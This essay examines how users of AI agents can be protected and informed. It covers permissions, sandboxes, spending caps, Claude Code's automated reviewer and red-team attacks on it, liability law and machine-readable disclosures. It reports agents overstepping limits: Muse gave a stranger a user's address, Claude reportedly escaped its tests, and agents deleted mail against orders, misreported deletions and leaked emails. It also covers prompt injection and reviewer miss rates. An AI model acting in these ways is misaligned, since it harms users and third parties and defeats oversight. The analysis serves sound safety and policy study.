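The evidence column guards against false claims, since an agent that never bought the ticket can't produce a charge from the card company. It helps much less with assumptions. Software can check whether a booking exists, but it can't easily tell that the agent took "near London" to include an airport 50 miles away, and an agent won't list an assumption it doesn't notice. Two participants in the last study worried that assumptions were missing when a report listed few or none. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their lists by hand, so a company that generates them automatically would have to test whether the lists are complete.

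The report should reach users while they can still undo what the agent did. If a traveller can cancel a flight free of charge until midnight, the company should send the report that evening, with the lines about the flight at the top.

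## Limits, defaults and automatic checks in place of user vigilance

Free cancellation until midnight helps the traveller only if she reads the report, spots the wrong date and acts in time. A card that refuses any charge above £700 works even if she reads nothing. Companies can add other protections that don't depend on her attention, though most still require her to know something.

### Narrow and expiring access

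An agent can't leak or delete data it can't access. According to Meta (2026), Muse, a personal agent the company launched in September 2026, lets people choose whether it may only read their email or also send it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that a permission can cover a single task, service, transaction or period. The traveller could give such an agent access to her calendar only for the London trip.

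The user would have to know what data the task needs, and people are bad at judging this. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 Americans which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. None of them got every decision right. Even when they correctly thought that a tool didn't need some piece of data, they shared it 38% of the time.

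Ending access can be harder than granting it. In *AC4A* (2026), a proposed system in which users describe permissions in plain language, removing one permission does not end access that another still covers. Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, still had permission to use a folder in any old session they reopened. As far as they could tell, they could permanently revoke that permission only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

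An expiry date also doesn't protect data the agent has already read. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, who says an agent with access to a credit card takes in all the card's past transactions within seconds, and there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Expiry protects the traveller from misuse after that date, but she is probably most exposed during the task, when the agent reads web pages that strangers wrote.

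### Isolated workspaces

An isolated workspace, or sandbox, separates an agent from the rest of the user's computer. Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Meta says the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them, and that a separate program called Sentinel must approve anything the agent sends to the internet.

Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. The traveller's agent needs her email, her calendar and the airlines' websites. A sandbox would protect her family photos but not the accounts she connected, so she still has to know what the agent can reach. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can delete the user's whole project folder. The agent can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox unless the user turns on a stricter setting.

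Sandboxes can fail outright. Michael and Roesner cite a July 2026 BBC report that Claude escaped its tests and hacked three organisations. In August, Meta also reported unexpected behaviour by its agents in cybersecurity tests (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

An agent can also do harm without leaving its workspace. Matt Robb, a Toronto man who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. While messaging the buyer, as it was supposed to, Muse accepted his offer and gave him Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account without Robb's knowledge. Sataua reports that Robb and the buyer later made amends.

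### Spending caps

Muse can pay with a one-time card number, so shops never get the real one. This prevents later charges to the same number but not a bad purchase. A spending cap limits the loss, but one high enough for every trip the traveller wants also allows wrong trips that cost the same. It stops only mistakes that cost more than any trip she would buy, such as ten tickets instead of one.

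She also needs to know what the cap applies to. A limit of £700 per purchase allows £7,000 across ten purchases, and a limit of £700 a month allows £8,400 a year. Neither limits losses that aren't charged to the card, such as a missed meeting. Muse's payment service adds free cover for lost or damaged goods and for some returns, but the loss and damage cover would not apply to a flight booked for the wrong day.

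### Delays and undo

A company can hold an email for an hour before it goes out, or keep deleted files for a month. The user then has to know that the agent acted and when the chance to reverse it ends. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems make reversibility clearer. A delay saves her from a mistake with a probability of

chance that she checks in time × chance that she recognizes the mistake

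Suppose she checks her agent's work once a day, at a time unrelated to when it makes bookings, and the agent holds each booking for 12 hours. She would see half of them in time. If she then spotted 54% of the wrong ones, as people did when they reviewed the browser agent's answers, she would stop about 27% of the wrong bookings. A 24-hour hold would stop 54%, and a ten-second hold would stop almost none. The fare may rise during the hold.

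Some actions only look reversible. A user can ask a colleague to ignore an email, but the colleague has already read it. Likewise, Robb's buyer still knows Robb's address.

Software can also decide which actions need checking by whether they can be undone. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without review, because programmers usually keep earlier versions. The same rule applies to users who keep no earlier versions, so they have nothing to restore if an edit goes wrong.

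### Actions that are never allowed

A prohibition protects the user only if software enforces it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

In Claude Code, a deny rule in the settings blocks matching commands in every mode. A prohibition that the user types into the conversation is weaker. According to Anthropic, the reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, so the prohibition is lost if the software shortens the conversation and drops that message. Users therefore need to know that typing "don't" doesn't protect them as reliably as setting a deny rule.

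Many prohibitions can't be turned into deny rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. An automatic classifier estimated that the built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of these rules, but the researchers' hand-labelled sample supports a much lower figure. A control can block a named command or file, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect file contents.

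To enforce a plain rule such as "never spend money", a program has to work out which tools spend money. Yan built one that reads each tool's description and tested it on 100 tools, including deliberately difficult ones. Its main label for a tool matched the human one 90% of the time. A tool's description could also be deliberately misleading. A user who saw only the rule would not know that it could fail for either reason.

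### Safe defaults

A default applies to everyone who never opens the settings, so it can protect people who don't know it exists. In Claude Code's auto mode, if the agent tries to delete a critical folder such as the user's home directory, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code blocks the deletion. After three unanswered prompts, it blocks such deletions without asking.

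Companies also choose defaults for their own benefit. Axios reports that Meta's default settings let it use the queries people send to its models, though people can turn this off. Users turn off defaults that interrupt them too often. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

### How automated review works

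Auto mode puts each action through a fixed sequence.

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. It suspends any rule broad enough to allow almost every command, since those commands would otherwise skip the review.
2. It lets through most actions that only read data, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends the rest, such as shell commands and web requests, to the reviewer, which is a separate model.
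4. The reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no check with instructions to lean towards blocking. If that check flags the action, the reviewer goes over the same material again with step-by-step reasoning.
5. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

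The reviewer receives the user's messages, the CLAUDE.md file and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which could contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked that name up or made it up. A separate program scans incoming files and pages for hidden instructions and warns the agent.

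By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside services, mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems, and commands that switch off a safety check. It also checks whether the user authorized the action. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project), and the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server. The reviewer should block this, because the user may have meant only the local copies. To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous.

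Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial data leaks.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding reasoning to auto mode's quick check makes the mode bearable to use, but it also lets more overreach through. If ten actions in 10,000 were harmful, the quick check alone would wrongly block about 850 harmless actions, while the full process would block about 40. The quick check alone would also stop one more of the ten harmful actions. The full process's 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

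In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automatic reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and doesn't recommend it as a replacement for human review of high-stakes systems.

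In a harmless session, the user should rarely start getting the questions again. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions at random, it would take about 5,000 actions to reach twenty blocks. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems.

### Testing the reviewer

Besides the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic published three comparisons.

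Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across these and the attacks Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the original rate was also 12% on the unseen attacks alone, the new rate there would be about 8%.

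These attacks were a harsher test than ordinary work, so the 7% miss rate doesn't apply to daily use. But a hijacked agent can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting past the reviewer, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 20% of the time.

The comparison of flagged sessions found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. It included only accounts that allowed Anthropic to use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity score of 7 or more, such as deleting records from a live database.

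The percentages leave out how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If auto mode sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often, perhaps because they run longer, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm per session.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test 72 attacks that hid instructions in the material an agent reads, each tried ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09% with permission checks switched off, so automatic review had little left to stop. Automatic review made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI's own version cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

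### Predicting what a user would allow

A reviewer that looks for danger doesn't account for what a particular person minds sharing. Wu and colleagues tried to predict this from the answers of 203 participants. Each participant made 20 sets of decisions, and for each piece of data could choose to always share it, share it this once, refuse this once, or never share it. The prediction system gave a language model the person's earlier decisions, some background details, and the choices of people who had answered similarly.

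The system predicted 85.1% of people's data-sharing decisions correctly. It would have shared 15.2% of the data that people had said never to share, and withheld 14.8% of what they had said always to share. When limited to its most confident predictions, it was 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of requests. With that limit, it would decide about 26 of every 100 requests, get one or two of them wrong, and leave the other 74 to the user.

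For someone with no history of decisions, the system was 66.9% accurate, which is worse than always predicting approval, since 69% of the answers in the data were approvals. Using the person's decisions on just one to four earlier requests raised the accuracy to 77.7%.

The researchers tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers, which people gave less than half the time on average. The accuracy figures therefore leave out the cases where people wanted to be asked again. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, in which case a system trained on real clicks would learn to copy approvals that users gave without thinking.

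### What proposals and products offer

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents and compared them with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, looking for three qualities.

- Twelve proposals kept the user's effort low, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them.
- Eleven wrote the rules in a formal notation with an exact meaning.
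- Twelve enforced the rules predictably, so that the same action always gets the same answer, which a language model can't guarantee.

None of the 21 proposals had all three. Combining them is hard because a rule in ordinary language has to be translated into an exact one, usually by a language model that may get it wrong. Michael and Roesner still think the combination is achievable. They name AC4A as one of the closest proposals, although it doesn't define its rules formally and leaves enforcement to outside tools. Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

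The commercial agents let users change permissions, but mostly offered a choice between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. In Codex, automatic review covers either every tool in a session or none. Claude's chatbot could use a tool without asking even when it was set to "Needs approval", and users could prevent this only by removing the chatbot's access to the tool. Michael and Roesner conclude that frequent prompts can create the "appearance" of control while users have less of it.

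### Fewer questions, better answers?

Critics could object that limits, defaults and automatic checks leave users uninformed and also remove their chance to approve what happens. A user who clicks through 200 prompts at least sees a description of each action. If a reviewer approves the actions instead, she may have no idea what her agent did, and nobody can say she agreed to any particular step.

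Defenders of automatic review argue that approval prompts weren't informing users anyway, and that users could read a few well-chosen ones properly. Meta executives made the first point to Axios, saying that people asked about every small action start to approve by reflex. Yan's results are evidence against the second, since people who had written standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked less overreach than people asked about every action.

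The content of prompts may matter more than their number, since people in another experiment refused far more of the harmful requests when the prompt gave the full facts and their consequence. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of plans. So the reply holds if the company uses the attention it saves to ask users fuller questions about what the agent is trying to do. Auto mode partly does the opposite, because it encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which removes questions about what the user wants as well as questions about danger.

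### Decisions that depend on preference

Some questions have no answer that suits everyone. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. This rule would not suit people who use a specialist travel service or people who never want to share their passport details.

Wu and colleagues report the spread of answers for each type of data, and for yes-or-no answers the size of the minority can be calculated from the spread. For a travel itinerary, the spread implies a split of about 62% to 38%, so even a rule that followed the majority would be wrong for about 38% of people. For music listening history, such a rule would be wrong for about 2%. The prediction system also did worst where people disagreed, with 59.1% accuracy on payment details and 63.6% on employment details.

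Many of the London trip's decisions are of this sort.

| Decision | What software can check | What only the traveller knows |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a non-refundable fare | The price is below her cap | Whether the saving is worth the risk that the meeting moves |
| Give a hotel site her phone number | The site is genuine | Whether she would rather book elsewhere |
| Search private messages for the address | The messages contain an address | Whether she minds the agent reading them |
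| Send the colleague her arrival time | The email address is right | Whether she wants the colleague to know |

She could settle some of these questions before the agent starts, by choosing the type of fare or listing who may have her number. But she would have to think of each one first, or the company would have to ask it.

Selling Robb's keyboard raised several such questions, including the lowest price he would take and whether a stranger could come to his house at night. Blocking every message with a home address would make it hard to sell anything for collection, but allowing them all would send buyers to people who weren't expecting them. Meta says Muse checks with people before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Days after the incident, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was still unclear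 whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on an authorization it already had.

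## Legal duties, liability and notices written for experts and software

If Muse did act on an authorization it already had, a setting Robb once chose may decide who is responsible for the stranger at his door. American privacy law gives similar power to notices that almost nobody reads. In *The Failure of Transparency*, his 2017 testimony to the US Congress, Ben-Shahar explained that consumers can waive almost every legal limit on the collection of their data. A company posts a notice or collects a click on "I agree", and most courts then find that the customer consented. He called such disclosures "an empty ritual", though they make the data collection lawful.

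### The case for dropping disclosure rules

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in 2010 that a disclosure rule works only if lawmakers, companies and readers all get a long series of things right, which rarely happens. They argued that better drafting does not help much because the decisions are complicated and most people would rather not make them.

Even a good notice competes with all the others for the reader's attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite the US mortgage form, which did well in tests after years of redesign. At closing, borrowers get it with about 50 other forms, so someone who set aside an hour for all of them would have about 70 seconds for each. Every new disclosure rule uses up some of the reader's attention, and no single agency has the authority to reduce the total number of forms.

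Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue in their 2010 paper that disclosure rules drive out better regulation. Politicians of all parties like these rules and companies prefer them to stricter ones, so a legislature can pass one and consider the problem solved. They say disclosure needs no replacement, because nothing is lost by dropping something useless. Their book compares disclosure with bloodletting, which doctors were right to give up before they had better treatments, and proposes a presumption against any new disclosure rule.

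### Replies to the critics

Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, accepts much of this but rejects the presumption, and would test each rule separately. Hygiene grades improved some restaurants' kitchens but did not work everywhere. Food-borne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles introduced them, but a later study of San Diego and New York found no health benefit. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and a New York restaurant's score in one year poorly predicted its score the next year. Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that accurate grades are hard to produce, while Bubb wants to know what Los Angeles did better.

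Bubb's strongest evidence for compulsory disclosure comes from salad dressing. Before a 1990 law required nutrition labels, US producers usually labelled their low-fat dressings and left the high-fat ones unlabelled. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once every bottle had a label, so many shoppers apparently hadn't guessed that a missing label meant a lot of fat. Users of AI agents may make the same mistake when safety information is missing, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for more than half of the safety entries they checked.

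A disclosure can also change products without informing buyers. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, calls the claim that disclosure almost never works "far too broad". Craswell distinguishes static disclosures, which help people choose among the products on sale, from dynamic ones, which give sellers a reason to improve them. A comprehension test can't detect the dynamic effect. If a company had to publish how often its agent books the wrong day, it might work to lower the figure because journalists and competitors would read it, even if travellers never did. Cranor, in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, points out that nutrition labels already give journalists material for articles about unhealthy food.

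Published statements also give regulators something to enforce. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had placed tracking cookies in Apple's Safari browser after telling Safari users it would not. Few users are likely to have read that statement, which was on a help page, but the case depended on it. Regulators can enforce a statement this way only if it is specific enough to be false, and "AI can make mistakes" is too vague for that.

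Some people defend disclosure as a right, regardless of its results. They would say that someone who hands over her inbox is entitled to find out what will happen to it, even if she is the only customer in 1,000 who asks. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could reply that companies may publish the facts without being forced to. But when labeling was voluntary, producers did not label the fatty salad dressings.

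These are all good reasons to make companies publish facts, but they don't justify treating a page the customer hasn't read as her agreement, or making her pay for what the agent does because the page says so.

### Who pays for a wrong booking

Suppose the traveller lives in the United States and has a meeting on Tuesday 9 March. Her agent uses her debit card to pay $280 for a non-refundable seat on Wednesday 10 March. She notices the wrong date two days after the booking, three weeks before the flight.

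The airline can hold her to the contract. Under section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which 49 states have adopted, programs can make a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The official comments treat such a program as a tool and hold its user responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw software that acts autonomously and left it to the courts to adapt the law.

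Section 10 lets an individual undo some mistakes. Arizona's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, covers errors that individuals make themselves while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also report the mistake promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. The section would help a customer who typed the wrong date into an airline's website that had no review page. It doesn't help the traveller, because her own agent made the error and probably clicked through a review page. Her case falls under ordinary contract law, which rarely releases a buyer from a mistake that the seller had no reason to notice.

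She could ask her bank for the money. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumer accounts, makes banks bear most of the loss from unauthorized transfers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explains that the rule's definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave her card, code or other means of access. Under the official interpretation in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer whose relative or co-worker spends more than she allowed is fully liable until she tells the bank that this person no longer has her permission. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, so the traveller would bear the $280.

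Other lawyers are less sure. Lande (2026), writing for the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns that purchases by AI could greatly increase banks' liability under Regulation E. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) says it is uncertain how the existing rules apply to such payments. The definition of an unauthorized transfer and its exception both refer to a "person", so a court would have to decide whether software counts, or whether the person is the company that runs it. Prompt injection raises another difficulty. The regulation protects a consumer if a thief gets her card details by fraud, but an attacker who hijacks her agent may never see those details, because the agent makes the payment.

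Regulation E also shows how a law can give a company a financial reason to provide notices. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a bank must have told a consumer about her liability and whom to contact before it can hold her liable for an unauthorized transfer, so a bank that omits the notice bears the loss.

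The traveller would probably do no better with a credit card. Her liability under the credit card rules depends on whether the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority, and she gave the agent her card. She also could not dispute the charge as a service she never received, since the airline is ready to fly her on Wednesday.

A right to reverse the purchase would avoid the question of authority. US airlines must either let customers cancel free of charge for 24 hours after booking or hold a fare that long without payment, provided the flight is at least a week away. This rule applies no matter who made the mistake, but the traveller is a day late. European law would not help her either, because the 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases excludes flights and hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

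Goodwin sees the greatest legal risk in disputes between users and the companies behind their agents. But terms like Google's make the user responsible, and few people would sue over $280. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and holds makers liable for defects without proof of fault. It compensates for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for a wasted fare alone.

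| Rule | Does she get the $280 back? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 10 | No | She made the error herself, on a site that gave her no chance to correct it |
| Regulation E (debit card) | Probably not | She had already told the bank that the agent no longer had her permission |
| US credit card rules | Probably not | She had never given the agent authority to use the card |
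| US 24-hour rule for flights | No | She noticed within a day, and the airline offers free cancellation |
| EU product liability | No | The error also caused an injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data |
| Refund promise from the agent's company | Yes | The company shows that she asked for Wednesday |

The company could usually prevent the error more cheaply than the traveller. Suppose the agent picks the wrong day in one booking in 100, and a program that compares the ticket with the calendar would catch half of these errors. At $280 a ticket, the program would save $1.40 per booking. If it cost five cents per booking to run, a company that had to refund wrong bookings would install it. A company that didn't have to refund them would benefit only through its reputation.

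Liability rules also have weak points. A traveller whose meeting has moved has a reason to claim that the agent misread the date, so somebody needs a reliable record of what she asked for, and the company usually keeps that record. If her approval made her bear the loss, the company would have a reason to ask her to approve everything. Approval prompts would then be a poor safeguard again, because users tire of them and click through. Card networks have not settled the matter. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling card disputes, reports that Visa added duties for agent platforms in October 2026 but no separate dispute rules for purchases by agents.

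### Duties of loyalty and care

The law already has rules for people who act on behalf of others. In the United States, courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the case law. A human travel agent owes the client loyalty, so may not take a secret commission for steering her to one airline. The agent must also tell her what she would want to know, work as carefully as a competent travel agent would, and stay within her instructions.

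In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that AI agents can't meet these duties. Much of their evidence comes from two studies, one in which Addison Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models as shopping advisers, and one in which Natalie Shapira and colleagues recorded how AI agents failed in use.

| Duty | What the law presupposes | A failure that Cheong and colleagues cite |
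|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The agent acts only for the client | Most of the 23 models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents |
| Disclosure | The agent knows what it has done | An agent reported deleting names that were still in its session |
| Care | There is an accepted standard of competent work | An agent reset a whole mail server to delete one email |
| Obedience | The agent knows who its client is | Agents disclosed 124 emails with sensitive data after someone other than the owner made an urgent request |

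They also argue that enforcement is harder against software than against a human agent. A human agent who cheats a client can lose money, reputation or freedom, but software can't be punished in these ways. Suing the people behind the software is also hard, because one company may train the model, another host it and a third build the product, and the user can't see which of them caused the failure.

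Cheong and colleagues' argument is strongest on loyalty, because the conflict comes from the companies' commercial interests, which better models won't remove. It is weaker on disclosure, because although a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, as they note, a client mostly wants facts such as the price and the date, which a system log can supply. Failures of care and obedience may become rarer as models improve, and Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that their examples could soon be out of date.

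They also say that nobody has defined what a careful AI agent does. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) makes a start by turning five duties into events that a program can find in the log of a negotiation. Loyalty, for example, means never accepting terms worse than the client's limit. An agent with a $300 limit that paid $299 for a $212 seat would pass, though its client would hardly call it loyal. The benchmark reports the lost saving separately.

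Since software can't be punished, most proposals put the duties on companies. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues for an overarching duty of loyalty because users may not know about a conflict of interest, and would otherwise have to write long instructions to guard against every possible one. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) add that computer scientists have neglected the third parties an agent deals with, such as the colleague and the hotel in the traveller's case. Cheong and colleagues suggest dividing duties among the companies involved, as a 1940 US law does for investment advisers and the firms around them. They would also hold companies liable without proof of fault for some kinds of harm, and require the company that has the evidence to show that it was not to blame.

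A duty of complete loyalty to the user would go too far, because an agent that put the user's wishes above everything would help commit fraud if asked. A narrower duty, such as a ban on undisclosed payments from sellers, is easier to write but still hard to enforce, because a traveller sees the flight the agent picked but not the cheaper one it passed over. A regulator could send the agent the same request many times, with and without a sponsored option, and compare what it buys.

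Cheong and colleagues also propose a step companies could take at once: telling users plainly that an AI agent is not a fiduciary, meaning someone legally bound to put the client first. They point out that financial advisers already make such statements. The precedent isn't encouraging, because Angela Hung and colleagues at the research institute RAND found in 2008 that investors struggled to tell the duties of brokers from those of advisers even after a plain explanation.

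### Making companies prove that customers understand

Lauren Willis, a law professor, proposed in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015) that regulators check what a firm's customers know instead of prescribing what the firm tells them. Independent examiners would question a sample of the customers, and the firm would have to show that enough of them understood the key facts about what they had bought.

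A firm could pass a test of customers' understanding by explaining its product better or by changing the product to fit what people expect. Suppose the pass mark is 85%, as in the American standard for safety symbols, and 80% of an agent's customers wrongly believe that it asks before paying. With better explanations alone, the firm would have to correct about four in five of them. If it made the agent ask, those customers would be right immediately, and the firm would need to convince only five more out of every 100 customers.

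The testing can be small and quick. With 400 customers and a true score of 85%, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. Elizabeth Howlett told the FTC workshop on disclosures that she could collect the data for an online study in one afternoon. At the same workshop, Craig Andrews warned against testing the wrong people and assuming that old results still hold. A company that updates its agent every few weeks would have to repeat the test often.

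Firms could also coach customers on the exam questions, or turn away people who seem likely to fail. A customer who passes may still not have the facts in mind when the agent asks her to approve a payment.

The closest working example is the Consumer Duty of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Since July 2023 it has required financial firms to communicate in ways that customers are likely to understand and can use to make timely, informed decisions. Firms must test important messages where appropriate and monitor the results. Unlike Willis's proposal, the Duty has no pass mark, and firms do their own testing.

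There is little evidence of the Duty's results. The FCA estimated in advance that firms would spend about £690 million to £2.4 billion on the initial changes. Its later reviews mostly describe what firms do, and there seems to be no published measurement of whether customers now understand more. Customers can't sue a firm for breaching the Duty. The Duty applies to financial services, so it would cover the traveller's card provider but usually not the company behind her agent.

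### Testing and certification by third parties

An independent laboratory could test the agent itself, for example by having it book 1,000 standard trips, and publish how many it got wrong. Users would then only need to recognize a seal or a grade. Outsiders can find faults that a company has missed, as Apollo Research did when it attacked the reviewer in Claude Code.

But the best-known seal for website privacy, which TRUSTe sold to the sites it certified, shows how a seal can mislead users. Benjamin Edelman, an economist, reported in 2011 that TRUSTe-certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones, because the seal attracted sites that needed to look respectable and TRUSTe did little to check them. In 2014 the company settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

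A certifier whose income comes from the companies it tests has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator might have to choose the laboratory or distribute the fees. The seal would also have to name the version tested and expire when the model changes. Even then, users might assume the seal covers more than it does. Howlett described people who assume that food labeled low-sodium is also low in fat. Similarly, a seal for secure payments could make people think that the agent also books the right day.

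### Notices that software reads

Software can read notices that people skip. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, began work on the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 1997 and published it in 2002. A site would describe its privacy practices in a file with a fixed vocabulary of 17 categories of data, 12 purposes, six types of recipient and five types of retention policy. Visitors would tell their browser once what they were willing to accept, and the browser would compare each site's file with those choices. Early supporters also wanted browsers to negotiate with sites, but the designers dropped the idea because it was complicated, industry had little interest, and some feared that it wouldn't benefit consumers.

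The idea worked in a laboratory study in which Cranor and colleagues asked 89 people to buy two products with their own credit cards through a search engine. Some of them saw a privacy rating for each shop in the results. Most people who saw no ratings bought from the cheapest shop, but a significant number of those who saw them paid more to buy from a shop with a better privacy policy, especially when the product was sensitive. The researchers had chosen the shops and arranged the prices, so the ratings were reliable and easy to compare.

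P3P failed on the open web. Cranor considers the lack of incentives the largest barrier. US companies had supported P3P while Congress and the FTC were threatening to regulate privacy, but lost interest once the pressure eased. They did have one reason to take part, because Microsoft's Internet Explorer blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks, unless they came with a short code summarizing the P3P policy.

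Companies therefore had a reason to supply a code, but not to make it truthful. Internet Explorer only searched the code for combinations of terms that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory, so it accepted terms that companies had made up. Amazon's code consisted of the single term "AMZN", and Facebook's at one point was "HONK".

Cranor and colleagues collected codes from 33,139 sites and found errors or inconsistencies in 11,176, about a third, including 21 of the 100 most visited sites. Thousands of sites used the same incorrect code, which the researchers traced to a Microsoft support page and several blog posts. Sites with a TRUSTe seal were as likely to have errors as other sites, and TRUSTe said its routine reviews did not include P3P. Users had trouble enforcing the codes in court. A judge dismissed a class action over Amazon's code in 2011, largely because the plaintiffs had not alleged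 any harm, but allowed one claim in a revised complaint to proceed in 2012.

P3P's designers also had trouble with the vocabulary. Cranor once counted about three dozen proposed types of recipient, as companies asked for finer distinctions that would make their sharing look less objectionable. The final version had six, but Cranor found no use for showing users more than three.

### Disclosures for the user's own agent

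Language models can now read ordinary prose, so sites no longer need a special file for software to understand their policies. In *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law*, a March 2026 post, Busch proposes "agentic disclosures". Sellers would publish more detailed and structured information than any human could use, and each consumer's agent would pick out what matters to that person. Busch prefers this to relaxing the disclosure rules for purchases by agents, which would put more risk on consumers, particularly those with poor agents. EU law already contains examples. The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish their terms in a machine-readable format, and digital passports with details of materials and repairs will become mandatory for various products between 2026 and 2030.

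The length of privacy policies would hardly matter if software read them. The 1,462 policies in McDonald and Cranor's estimate contain about 3.7 million words and would take a person 244 hours to read. Software could read them all for about $5, assuming a price of $1 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). A traveller's agent could check a hotel's policy before entering her phone number, and ask her only if the hotel sells such data.

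A notice that an agent can read easily may still be false, and sellers would have the same reason to mislead agents that they had to mislead Internet Explorer. An agent should at least treat a missing or meaningless answer as a refusal to answer. It would also need to know what its user minds, which Wu and colleagues found hard to predict for payment details. Where a clause is so vague that privacy experts disagree about its meaning, an agent will pick one reading, and the user may never learn that there was another.

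Reading prose also exposes the agent to prompt injection, since a dishonest site could hide instructions in its privacy policy. A fixed vocabulary like P3P's is harder to abuse because a yes-or-no answer about telemarketing has no room for a hidden command.

### Who informs the user about the reader

The agent would spare the traveller from reading the policies of the 520 new sites her errands might involve in a year, but a fault in it could affect all 520 decisions. She would still need to know how accurately it reads and whose interests it serves. Suppose 30 of the sites sell phone numbers. If the agent misreads one policy in ten at random, about three of the 30 will get her number. If its maker has told it to overlook the policies of commercial partners, every partner that sells numbers will get hers, and the agent will still report that it checked every policy.

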